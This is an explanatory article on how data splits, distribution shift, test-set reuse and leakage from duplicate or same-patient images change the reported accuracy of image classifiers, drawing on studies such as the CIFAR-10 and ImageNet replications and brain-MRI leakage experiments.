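# How training, validation and test splits change the reported accuracy of image models

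## What does a split decide about a model's score?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat", "pneumonia" or "school building". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled pictures by adjusting internal numbers, called parameters, until the network's answers match the labels. The usual measure of quality is accuracy, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) defines as the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions.

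Accuracy on the training pictures is almost no evidence of accuracy on new ones. A program could score 100% by storing every training picture with its label, yet do no better than guessing on a new picture. So developers hold some pictures back and test on those. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning relies on. The reported accuracy depends on which pictures are held back as well as on the model.

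### Training, validation and test sets

A split divides a labelled image collection into three parts. The network learns its parameters from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose the architecture, the number of rounds of training, and how high the network's output must be before it reports a disease. They use the test set only after those choices are final, to compute the score they report.

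Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that pictures used to decide when to stop training are still development data, whatever the developer calls them. If a developer picks the version with the best validation score out of twenty, that version probably owes part of its lead to luck, so its score tends to be too high. Testing it on a fresh set of pictures removes this advantage.

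A test score estimates the model's accuracy over a whole population of images, which nobody can observe directly. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the free online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares this to estimating the average height of a large population by measuring a sample. A large sample from a basketball club would give a precise estimate of the average height of basketball players, not of the wider population. Similarly, adding test images reduces the chance error but doesn't change which population the images come from.

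The split determines which population a test set represents. Suppose a hospital has scanned both eyes of every patient. If its engineers split the scans at random into training and test sets, many patients will have one eye in each. The score then estimates accuracy on further scans of patients the model was trained on. That may be the right measure for a device that follows the same patients for years, but it is the wrong one for a device that screens new patients, and probably too high. Averaging the scores from repeated random splits makes the estimate steadier but doesn't correct this, because every such split measures accuracy on the same population.

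Baygin and colleagues advise first deciding what will be new when the model is used (an image, a patient, a device or a medical centre), then splitting the data by that unit. A group-disjoint split keeps all images from the same patient, place, camera or other unit in the same set, which guards against one common form of leakage. Leakage is information that reaches the model during training and makes the test easier than the intended use would be.

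The deployment distribution, meaning the images the model will process in use at their real frequencies, is usually the population that matters. A test score reflects performance in use only to the extent that the test images resemble a sample from that distribution.

### How test images can differ from training images

The default is the IID (independent and identically distributed) split, a random split in which all parts are meant to be independent draws from one distribution. For example, someone might shuffle 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs from one website, then use 8,000 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. Each part then has roughly the same share of cats, of blurred pictures and of pictures with a sofa in them. Shuffling makes the parts alike, but it doesn't make the pictures independent of one another if, say, thirty of them show the same cat on the same afternoon.

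Test images from the training distribution form an in-distribution test set, and test images from a different one form an out-of-distribution test set. "Different" covers several situations, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. Write x for an image and y for its label, p for frequencies in the training data and q for frequencies in the test data. The frequency of an image together with its label factors in two ways:

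p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Covariate shift changes how often each image occurs, but not which label a given image has. Label shift changes how often each label occurs, while the mix of images within each label stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out both in a table.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of images changes but the correct label for a given image stays the same, so the test data follow q(x) · p(y | x). Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to label cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training set contained no images that looked like it.

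**Label shift** is a change in how common each class is, from p(y) to q(y), while the distribution of images within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. The test data then follow q(y) · p(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays when 0.1% of its patients have the disease. The following January, the detector flags 5% of patients. This is label shift if pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray.

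The two can coincide. Where an image leaves room for doubt they come apart: during an outbreak the same ambiguous shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia than it was in August, so p(y | x) has moved and covariate shift is the wrong description. Where the picture settles the label, as with most photographs of cats and dogs, doubling the share of cats satisfies both definitions. (If the meaning of the labels changes, as when doctors revise a diagnosis, the textbook speaks of concept shift. Dividing a collection differently doesn't alter what its labels mean.)

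**Subpopulation shift** is a change in the mix of subgroups within the classes. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, give the example of a model that learns the class "dog" from poodles and terriers and then has to recognise Dalmatians. In symbols, the data are a mixture of groups with weights that add up to one, and the weights change from α to β:

α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … → β₁q₁ + β₂q₂ + …, with each qᵢ = pᵢ

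Researchers use the term "subpopulation shift" inconsistently, which causes confusion. In the *BREEDS* example, the dogs belong to a breed that is missing from training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for groups that do occur in training, but in different proportions. It uses "domain generalization" when the test images come from domains with no training images, where a domain is a source of images with its own characteristics, such as one hospital, camera location or drawing style. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is not sharp, since a test domain may appear in training at a very low frequency. *Change is Hard* (2023) also lists class imbalance as a type of subpopulation shift, which makes label shift a special case. The same formula applies under all these definitions, because a group absent from training is a group with a training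 weight of zero.

A split can also work without recorded categories such as hospital, camera or breed. A neural network represents an image as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the distance between two embeddings is used to measure how similar the images are. An adversarial split makes the test set as unlike the training set as possible, usually by this measure. It is one form of adversarial subsampling, which means choosing test examples so that the score comes out low. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) describes a software library that takes the embeddings of a collection and returns lists of training and test examples.

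### The score as a weighted average

Suppose the test set falls into groups that don't overlap and that together cover all of it. Then

accuracy = sum over groups of (share of the group in the test set) × (accuracy on that group)

A model's accuracy on a test set is the average of its accuracy on each kind of image, weighted by that kind's share of the set. This holds for any model and any images. Suppose a model labels 95% of day images and 60% of night images correctly, and the test set holds 180 day images and 20 night images. The model gets 171 of the day images and 12 of the night images right. That is 183 out of 200, or 91.5%, which equals 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%.

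If a new test set has equal numbers of day and night images, the same model scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%, 14 points lower than before.

Changing the mix of these day and night images can't push the score below 60% or above 95%, because a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest terms. A score below 60% would mean that accuracy within some group had changed, which can happen when the group contains different images. The 60% was measured on these particular night images and may not hold for night images from a cheaper camera.

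The groups can also be the classes themselves, and then the formula shows how label shift affects a score. Under label shift, the class shares change but the distribution of images within each class does not. Lipton and colleagues prove that a fixed model then gives each answer as often within each class as before, because its answers depend only on the image. Only the class shares in the formula change.

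The proportion of each class in a test split can make accuracy a misleading measure of how useful a model is. A model that answers "healthy" to every X-ray has an accuracy of 99.9% when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and 95% when 5% do. Many researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, so that common classes do not dominate. This model gets 100% on healthy patients and 0% on sick ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50% at both pneumonia rates.

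Balanced accuracy corrects only for the mix of classes. If the share of night pictures rises within every class, it falls just as plain accuracy does. It also weights all classes equally, so for a model that detects pneumonia, it estimates accuracy at a clinic where half the patients have pneumonia, a mix that no clinic has.

### Changing the test and changing the training

So far the model has stayed fixed while the test set changed. In practice, changing the test set usually changes the model too, because each image can belong to only one set. If no other night images are available, adding some to the test set means removing them from training.

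In the invented example, the new split has equal numbers of day and night images in the test set and no night images in the training set. When the developers train the model again, its accuracy stays at 95% on day images but falls from 60% to 45% on night images. The score is now 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%. The table adds the remaining combination, the old test mix with the new training set.

| Test set | Night images in training? | Accuracy on day images | Accuracy on night images | Score |
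|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% day, 10% night | yes | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| 50% day, 50% night | yes | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| 90% day, 10% night | no | 95% | 45% | 90.0% |
| 50% day, 50% night | no | 95% | 45% | 70.0% |

A split therefore affects a score by changing what is in the test and what the model has learned. Changing the test mix accounts for 14 points of the 21.5-point fall between the first and last rows, because the original model was already less accurate on night images. Only the remaining 7.5 points come from the missing training images. Someone who sees only those two rows may wrongly attribute the whole fall to the model performing badly in conditions it has never met.

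The measured effect of changing the training data also depends on the test mix. Under the old mix, removing night images from training lowers the overall score by only 1.5 points, because night images make up a tenth of the test set and accuracy on them falls by 15 points. A developer who tested on that mix could easily attribute the drop to chance and miss that the model had become much worse at night.

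Researchers can separate the effect of a distribution shift from the difficulty of the test images by holding those images fixed and changing only the training data. Koh and colleagues recommend this over the more common practice of training one model, testing it on both held-out images from the training distribution and shifted images, and calling the difference in scores the effect of the shift. Their example is a program that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, and tightly packed heads are harder to pick out. If the North American test fields are denser, even a program trained only on North American wheat will score lower there, and researchers using the common method will mistake that difficulty for an effect of the shift.

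The cleaner comparison trains one model on images from the training distribution and another on the same number of images from the test distribution, then tests both on the same images. Any gap between their scores is due to what they learned. This requires many labelled images from the test distribution, and a shortage of those is often why the developers trained on something else. As a compromise, Koh and colleagues suggest replacing part of the original training set with images from the test distribution while keeping its size about the same. The second model then has to fit both kinds of image, so its score may be a little low and the measured gap a little small.

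## How far can the score on a random split be trusted?

An IID split removes the shift between training and test images. If developers choose a model without using the test set, and the test images are independent draws from one distribution, the score may be a little high or low, but its average over many such test sets equals the model's accuracy on the whole distribution. Developers can also calculate the typical size of this error in advance. These guarantees hold regardless of how the model works or what the images show.

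The guarantee does not hold if the test images are related to one another or if developers used them to choose the model. It also applies only to images from the same distribution as the test set.

### The size of the chance error

Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the model's true accuracy is p, a single answer has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent answers then has a standard error, meaning a typical distance from p, of

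standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the score on 10,000 test images is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. About 95% of test sets of that size would give a score between 89.4% and 90.6%, which is within two standard errors of the true accuracy. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.95 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

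The formula applies to one model's score. When two models are tested on the same images, chance affects the gap between their scores less, because an easy set of images raises both. The standard error of the gap depends on how often exactly one model is right. If that happens on 4% of 10,000 images, the standard error is about √(0.04 / 10,000), or 0.2 percentage points. With a separate test set for each model, it would be about 0.4 points.

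All of this assumes independent images, and many collections hold several images of each patient, animal or street. If a model reads one of a patient's scans correctly, it will probably read the others correctly too, so the second scan adds less information than a scan of somebody new. Let m be the number of images per patient and r the correlation between the model's being right on one image and its being right on another of the same patient. The variance of a patient's total is then m individual variances plus m(m − 1) shared terms, each r times as large. Compared with independent images, the variance grows by a factor of

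1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, ten from each of 1,000 patients, and the model's errors on images from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the measured accuracy is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be if the images were independent, so the set gives about as precise an estimate as 1,800 independent images. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.3.

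Taking more pictures of the same people barely helps. With 100 images per patient the set grows to 100,000 images, but its effective size only rises to about 1,980, and it can never pass 2,000. Spreading the original 10,000 images over 2,000 patients, five each, would give an effective size of about 3,300. (The correction widens the error bar. It does nothing about the separate problem of patients who also appear in the training set.)

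### Stratification and cross-validation

A random draw can also leave a rare class badly represented. If 50 of 10,000 images show a rare bird and the developers draw 1,000 for testing, they expect five of these images but could easily get two or eight. Stratification prevents this by shuffling and dividing each class separately, so every part has the same class proportions as the whole.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small collection of images. *Comparing Cluster-Based Cross-Validation Strategies for Machine Learning Model Evaluation* (Spezia, Fontanari and Recamonde-Mendoza, 2025) calls the k-fold version the most common. Developers divide the collection into k parts, or folds, train a model on all but one, and test it on the one left out. They repeat this until every fold has been the test set, then report the average score. Every image is used for testing exactly once, but developers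 have to train k models.

Spezia and colleagues compared several ways of forming the folds on 20 datasets. When some classes were much rarer than others, ordinary stratified folds gave the lowest bias and variance. On balanced data, a method that also spread clusters of similar examples across the folds did better. The study tested classical models such as decision trees, so the ranking may not hold for image networks.

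The average score over folds describes a training procedure more than any one model, and each fold's model is trained on slightly less data than the final model will be. The fold scores are also not independent, because the models share training images. With five folds, any two models have three quarters of their training images in common, so the spread between fold scores is only a rough guide to the chance error.

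In practice, the score varies little from one random split to another. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues re-split CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as frog and truck. They made five new splits, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and trained three networks on each. A VGG network, a standard design from 2014, scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, against 93.6% on the official test set. The other two networks also varied by no more than half a point. This is about the variation expected from the formula, which gives a standard error of 0.24 points at 94% accuracy.

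### Collecting CIFAR-10 and ImageNet again

Scores from five random splits of one collection can agree closely and still all reflect whatever is peculiar to that collection. Recht and colleagues therefore built new test sets from the original sources, following the original procedures. If a random split measures accuracy on new images of the same kind, as people usually assume, models should score about the same on these new sets.

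CIFAR-10's creators took their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails filed under search keywords, and paid students to pick out the good ones. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword. The mix of keywords was odd, with "stealth bomber" the most common for "airplane", but they kept to it when collecting new images, using the 25 most common keywords in each class. One team member did the students' job, choosing about 9,000 candidates with existing CIFAR-10 pictures alongside for comparison. A second did the researchers' job of removing doubtful ones. From the rest they sampled 2,000 images in the original keyword proportions, and removed near-duplicates of the old images.

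ImageNet is much larger, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, which developers treat as a test set. The split was never strictly IID, since the training images came from several search engines and the validation images almost entirely from the photo site Flickr. Recht and colleagues recreated the validation set with new photos. They searched Flickr for photos from the period just after ImageNet's collection ended, and sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might have relied on a model trained on ImageNet. This gave them 208,145 candidate images.

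Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked those that contained a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture. The share who ticked it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how plainly the picture shows its class. The grids also contained some original validation images, so that the same workers judged both old and new images. For each class, the team drew ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, and checked all 10,000 by hand. They ran no models on the new images until they had finished both sets.

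Every model scored lower on the new test sets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points. The best network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older method without deep learning fell from 83.3% to 67.9%. On ImageNet, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points, and the best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original test sets. Recht and colleagues estimated that the ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

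Chance can't explain this, because a 95% interval for a score on 10,000 images extends at most one point either way. Cross-validation didn't reveal it either. The team took five folds of 50,000 images from ImageNet's training set and added the validation images to the training set to keep its size the same. They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used network, for each fold and measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

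| Test images | ResNet-50, top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original validation set | 92.5% |
| Five re-splits of ImageNet | 92.5% to 92.6% |
| New test set | 84.7% |

Accuracy varied by no more than a tenth of a point across the re-splits, but it was almost eight points lower on the new set. Cross-validation had given a very precise estimate of accuracy on the existing collection. The new collection turned out to be a different population, even though it had been carefully built to match.

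The new CIFAR-10 test images were hard to distinguish from the old ones. Recht and colleagues trained a network to tell them apart, and it was right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised a VGG network's score on the other half by at most half a percentage point. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from both sets and did about equally well on each. The trial was small, but it suggests that people found the new images no harder than the old ones.

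For ImageNet, the team found that one property, selection frequency, changed the scores a great deal. They drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, changing only the selection frequency they required.

| Test set | How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | to match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
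| Threshold0.7 | at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | the highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original validation images averaged 0.71. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy, with one guess per image. The team checked the photographs in all three sets by hand, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. That gap is about as wide as the range of scores among the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet, from 2012, and models tuned to match it. Changing how many annotators must agree before a picture is included could therefore raise or lower a model's score by the equivalent of several years of apparent progress.

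### Had developers worn out the old test sets?

The most obvious possible cause was repeated use of the same test images. For almost ten years, researchers had tried out ideas on them and kept those that scored well, so some of the gains could have been specific to those images.

Reporting the best of many models tested on the same images overstates its accuracy only slightly if the models were built without using the test results. Suppose researchers test 1,000 unrelated models, all with a true accuracy of 90%, on 10,000 images. The best model will score about 91%, which is one percentage point, or about 3.2 standard errors, too high. Real models make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks this error further. The error can be larger when each new model builds on the test results of the last, and in theory it can be very large.

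Recht and colleagues tested whether repeated use of the old test images had inflated scores. Later models had been through more rounds of selection on those images, so if their progress was partly an illusion, their gains should have shrunk on new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on ImageNet with about 1.1. The re-splits are also evidence against such inflation, because scores stayed about the same on images that had not been used for testing before. The evidence from the re-splits is a little weaker than it looks, since developers also adjust their methods to do well on the training images.

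Repeated use of the test set could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, since uniform inflation would not make the later models' gains fade. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would require a second test set, split off at random when the dataset was created and then kept hidden. They knew of none for either benchmark.

Competitions come close to that design. On Kaggle, entrants see their scores and a public ranking on one held-out set throughout the competition, and a second set, used once, decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), their results showed that the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the final one, even with thousands of teams competing.

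It is less clear why reusing a test set does so little harm. Researchers may try only a narrow range of models, so few of them can fit the test set by luck. The number of classes may also matter, since *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that having many possible labels limits the bias from reuse. The studies that found little harm are only partly reassuring, because they observed what researchers happened to do. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that none of them isolated the case in which developers tune every model in a comparison directly on the test images, which it describes as common practice.

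### The dispute about selection frequency

Accuracy was 12 points lower on the new ImageNet images, even though they seemed to match the old ones on selection frequency, which predicted accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the images didn't really match.

With about ten workers per picture, the measured selection frequency is only a noisy estimate of the true one, the share of all workers who would select the picture. ImageNet's validation images had already passed a quality filter, so their true frequencies were mostly high, while the new Flickr candidates were of mixed quality. A Flickr picture that measures 0.75 therefore probably has a true frequency below 0.75, and an ImageNet picture with the same measurement probably has one above it. Matching pictures by measured frequency thus tends to pair a harder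 Flickr picture with an easier ImageNet one, even though the noise itself favours neither source.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. One pile holds coins that always land heads, another holds fair coins, and you flip each coin ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Its results so far are the same as a rigged coin's, so you can only find out that it's fair by flipping it more.

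They also worked out a simple model. Give the true frequencies of the Flickr candidates a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β, and those of ImageNet the same curve with α raised by one. If n workers judge each picture, the matched set has the distribution

n / (n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Flickr

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the result is 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr. Adding workers shrinks the Flickr share, but no finite number of workers removes it.

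To see whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture, with original and new images mixed in the same grids. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom's team paid more and admitted only workers with good records. The original data supported the same conclusion, since the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14 when the team repeated the matching with five workers' answers per picture instead of ten.

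They then estimated how models would have scored if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker readings cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7, but those readings are still noisy, so some of the same bias remains. A standard statistical correction reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The last figure is the one usually quoted, but it depends most on modelling choices, and "around four or five points" would also be a fair estimate.

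The correction also weakens part of the case against repeated use as the cause of the gap. After it, a point gained on the old ImageNet images comes with 1.01 points on the new ones, give or take 0.09. Later models therefore no longer have a growing advantage, though their gains still show no sign of fading on the new images. Engstrom and colleagues can't say how much of the remaining gap is due to repeated use, other differences between the images, or biases they didn't model.

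I would not want the correction to restore much confidence in the original score.

The new pictures came from the same website and passed the same checks, and workers ticked them only 4.5 points less often. By this account, that difference lowered the models' accuracy by about eight points. The images a model is given in use have usually passed no such filter.

### What relabelling and newer models add

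Both teams used ImageNet's labels, which allow only one correct answer per image. Many photographs show several things, and a model that answers "desk" for a picture labelled "computer mouse" may be right. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues tested 315 models on the original validation set and the matched new set, now known as ImageNet-V2. Under the usual scoring, the models lost 6 to 14 points on the new set. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one.

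This probably overstates how far the gap closes, because different teams had relabelled the two sets, and accepting more classes as correct in one set raises the scores on that set. The teams assigned more than one valid class to about 16% of the original images and 48% of the new ones. An earlier team that labelled 1,000 images from each set found 30% and 34%.

A new count supports this doubt. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole original validation set with trained annotators. They found several valid classes in 33.3% of the images, twice the share in the labels that Anzaku and colleagues used. They also judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found no object from any of the 1,000 classes in 3.8% of the images.

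Correcting the labels left EVA-02, the strongest ImageNet-trained classifier in the comparison, at about 91%, but raised GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. A likely reason is that classifiers trained on ImageNet learn its labelling habits, including its mistakes, and score higher when the validation labels share them. If an error runs through the whole collection, a random split puts it in both the training and validation sets, so the score doesn't reveal it.

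Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images have wrong labels too. Because this is a lower bound, it doesn't show whether ImageNet-V2's labels are better or worse than the original set's, or how much of the accuracy gap between the two sets comes from wrong labels.

Newer models lose less accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than older ones did. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 36 models average 79% on the original validation set and 72% on ImageNet-V2. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to earlier models predicts about 67.5% on ImageNet-V2. Broader training data may have helped, and some of the models may have been trained on the ImageNet-V2 images, which have been online since 2019. The 7-point gap is still about fifteen times the standard error of a 72% score on 10,000 images.

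## How much do related images on both sides of a split raise the score?

Image collections often contain groups of related images, such as ten scans of one patient, forty frames of one street or two copies of one photograph. Images in a group look alike and usually have the same label. If a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, a model can label the test images correctly without having learned the class. It can recognize the shape of one patient's skull, the noise of one scanner or the shopfronts of one street and repeat the label that went with them in training, which doesn't work for a new patient or street.

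The effect on the score follows from the weighted average in the first section. If a share s of the test images have a relative in the training set, then

score − accuracy on unrelated images = s × (accuracy on related images − accuracy on unrelated images)

A split can therefore leak a lot but inflate the score very little, if the model would have got the related images right anyway. The formula measures the effect of leakage only if the related images are otherwise no easier than the other test images, so researchers need a control.

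### Copies and near-copies

The most closely related images are copies. Barz and Denzler reported in 2020 that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, and 10% of those in the 100-class CIFAR-100, had a near-duplicate in the training set, and they released cleaned test sets. On CIFAR-10, a network that is 94% accurate on the other images gains at most 0.2 points (3.3% × 6%) from recognising every copy. Copies therefore explain little of the 3- to 15-point drop that Recht and colleagues measured on new images.

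Other collections contain far more related images than CIFAR. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compares the CIFAR rates with those of ten collections of mostly malicious computer programs drawn as pictures. Usually, each byte of a program becomes one grey pixel. Variants of the same malicious program produce similar textures, and a classifier typically has to name a program's family.

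People who build such collections usually remove duplicates by file hash, a short code that changes if any byte of the file changes. But two Android apps with the same program code and different signing certificates have different file hashes and identical images. In MalNet-Tiny, a collection of 87,430 images, no file hash occurs twice, yet 14.9% of the test images match a training image pixel for pixel.

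Hashing the pixels instead of the file finds these copies. To catch near-duplicates as well, Larson and Leach computed a perceptual hash of each image, a 64-bit code that changes little when the picture changes little. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their codes differed in at most four bits. Including near-duplicates raised the share of affected test images in MalNet-Tiny to 36.2%.

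They then retrained networks on seven of the collections, once with an ordinary random split and once after reducing every set of near-copies to a single image. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on the five collections for which they also measured the share of affected test images. (The shares refer to the published split where a collection has one, and the accuracies to new random splits.)

| Collection | Test images with a copy or near-copy in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, near-copies removed |
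|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% |

The differences for Malimg and Dumpware10 are small enough to be due to chance. A third of Malimg's test images have a near-copy in the training set, but the network also classifies 99% of the images without one correctly, so recognising copies can raise the score very little.

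Removing near-copies also shrinks the training set, and MaleVis loses 58% of its images. To test whether the smaller training set alone lowered accuracy, Larson and Leach kept the test images fixed, removed all images related to them from the remaining pool, and trained either on one image from each set of near-copies or on the whole pool. The whole pool had up to 2.3 times as many images, yet accuracy differed by no more than 1.3 points. Extra copies in training therefore made very little difference, and the fall in the table must come from test images that used to have a copy in training.

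They also used a single trained model to compare test images with and without a near-copy in the training set. On MalNet-Tiny's published split, accuracy was 22 points lower on images without one, after adjusting for the mix of classes. Since 36.2% of the test images had a near-copy, this implies that near-copies raised the overall score by about 8 points, close to the 8.4 points found by retraining.

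Perceptual hashes work less well on scanned documents. Two scans of one page differ in noise and tilt, and two invoices on the same printed form differ in the text typed into them. Larson and Leach (2026) counted both kinds of pair as duplicates in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, their audit of the standard dataset for document classification, which holds 400,000 pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The task is to name the type of document, so a model trained on one copy of a form can label another by recognizing the form.

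To find duplicates, they first computed an embedding of every page with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and retrieved the ten most similar training pages for each test page. They then counted a pair as duplicates only if the two images had at least 100 matching points and some overlapping text. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, the method made no false matches and found 83% of the true ones. It found a training duplicate for 35.2% of the test pages, which is a low estimate because the method misses some true matches. The share runs from 2% of file folders to 82% of specifications. The overall share is almost the same for the validation set, so reshuffling the pages between splits wouldn't help.

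ResNet-50 scored 90.9% on all the test pages and 87.7% on those without a detected duplicate, which implies about 96.8% on the rest. Leaving out the duplicated pages lowered the score of every model trained on the collection, by 1.8 to 4.2 points.

To check whether the remaining pages were simply harder, Larson and Leach tested models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP and only chose among the category names. The scores of five image models and one text model changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points, so the remaining pages were about as easy for them as the full set. The scores of four large language models that read the text of the pages changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points, so the check is less conclusive for models that rely on text.

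Differences in label quality account for part of the fall. Annotators found fault with, or were unsure about, 13% of the labels on the remaining pages, compared with 9% on the duplicated pages. With corrected labels and retrained models, the fall was 0.9 to 3.1 points.

Checks that compare hashes also miss mirrored copies, because flipping an image changes its hash. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports that 79% of the test images in a popular Kaggle collection of brain tumour scans have a copy in the training set, and most of these copies are mirrored or rotated. The collection contains 1,755 slices from one source two to five times each, even though its description says it is free of leakage.

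### Different pictures of the same patient

Two different pictures of one person are still related, so a collection can pass every check for duplicates and still leak information between the training and test sets. The problem is worst for scans. A head MRI is a stack of pictures, each showing a slice through the brain, and many developers have split the slices at random, which can put slices from one person in both sets.

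Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much accuracy rises when slices from the same person's scan appear in both the training and test sets. They trained three networks to tell patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, using five-fold cross-validation. They compared assigning slices to the folds at random with keeping all of a person's slices in the same fold. Each dataset was half patients and half healthy people, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The ranges cover the three networks.

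| Collection | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| ADNI (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| PPMI (Parkinson's) | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Versilia (Parkinson's) | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

For the last row, Yagis and colleagues randomly labelled each person in OASIS "patient" or "healthy". Because the labels were random, the networks could do well only by recognising the person and recalling the label. They were about 95% accurate. On the Parkinson's scans with real labels, the networks scored 93 to 98% on shuffled slices but did no better than guessing on new people, so the high scores are no evidence that they had learned anything about the disease.

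Yagis and colleagues report inflation of 29 to 55 percentage points. The 55 comes from one network on the smallest collection, where the three networks averaged 46. Yagis and colleagues also warn that their networks overfitted badly. Most scored close to 100% on the training slices even when they failed on new people. Better-tuned networks might have done better on new people, which would have narrowed the gap.

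Related images on both sides of a split have also inflated published results. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes a failed attempt to reproduce a study that reported accuracies of up to 99.99%. When the replicators split the data by person, their accuracy was far below the original figures. Splitting by slice brought the median accuracy to 84%, which was much closer but still lower.

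Some studies may still put images from the same person on both sides of the split. In *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 systematic review, about 31% of the studies used slices or patches of scans. Few of those that fed them to convolutional networks reported keeping each person on one side.

Inflation this large isn't typical. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used 10,661 pictures of single blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia, to compare splitting the cells at random with keeping all of each person's cells on the same side of the split. It reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous cell gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. One classifier scored 0.920 with the random split and 0.880 with the split by person.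 The other scored 0.916 and 0.878.

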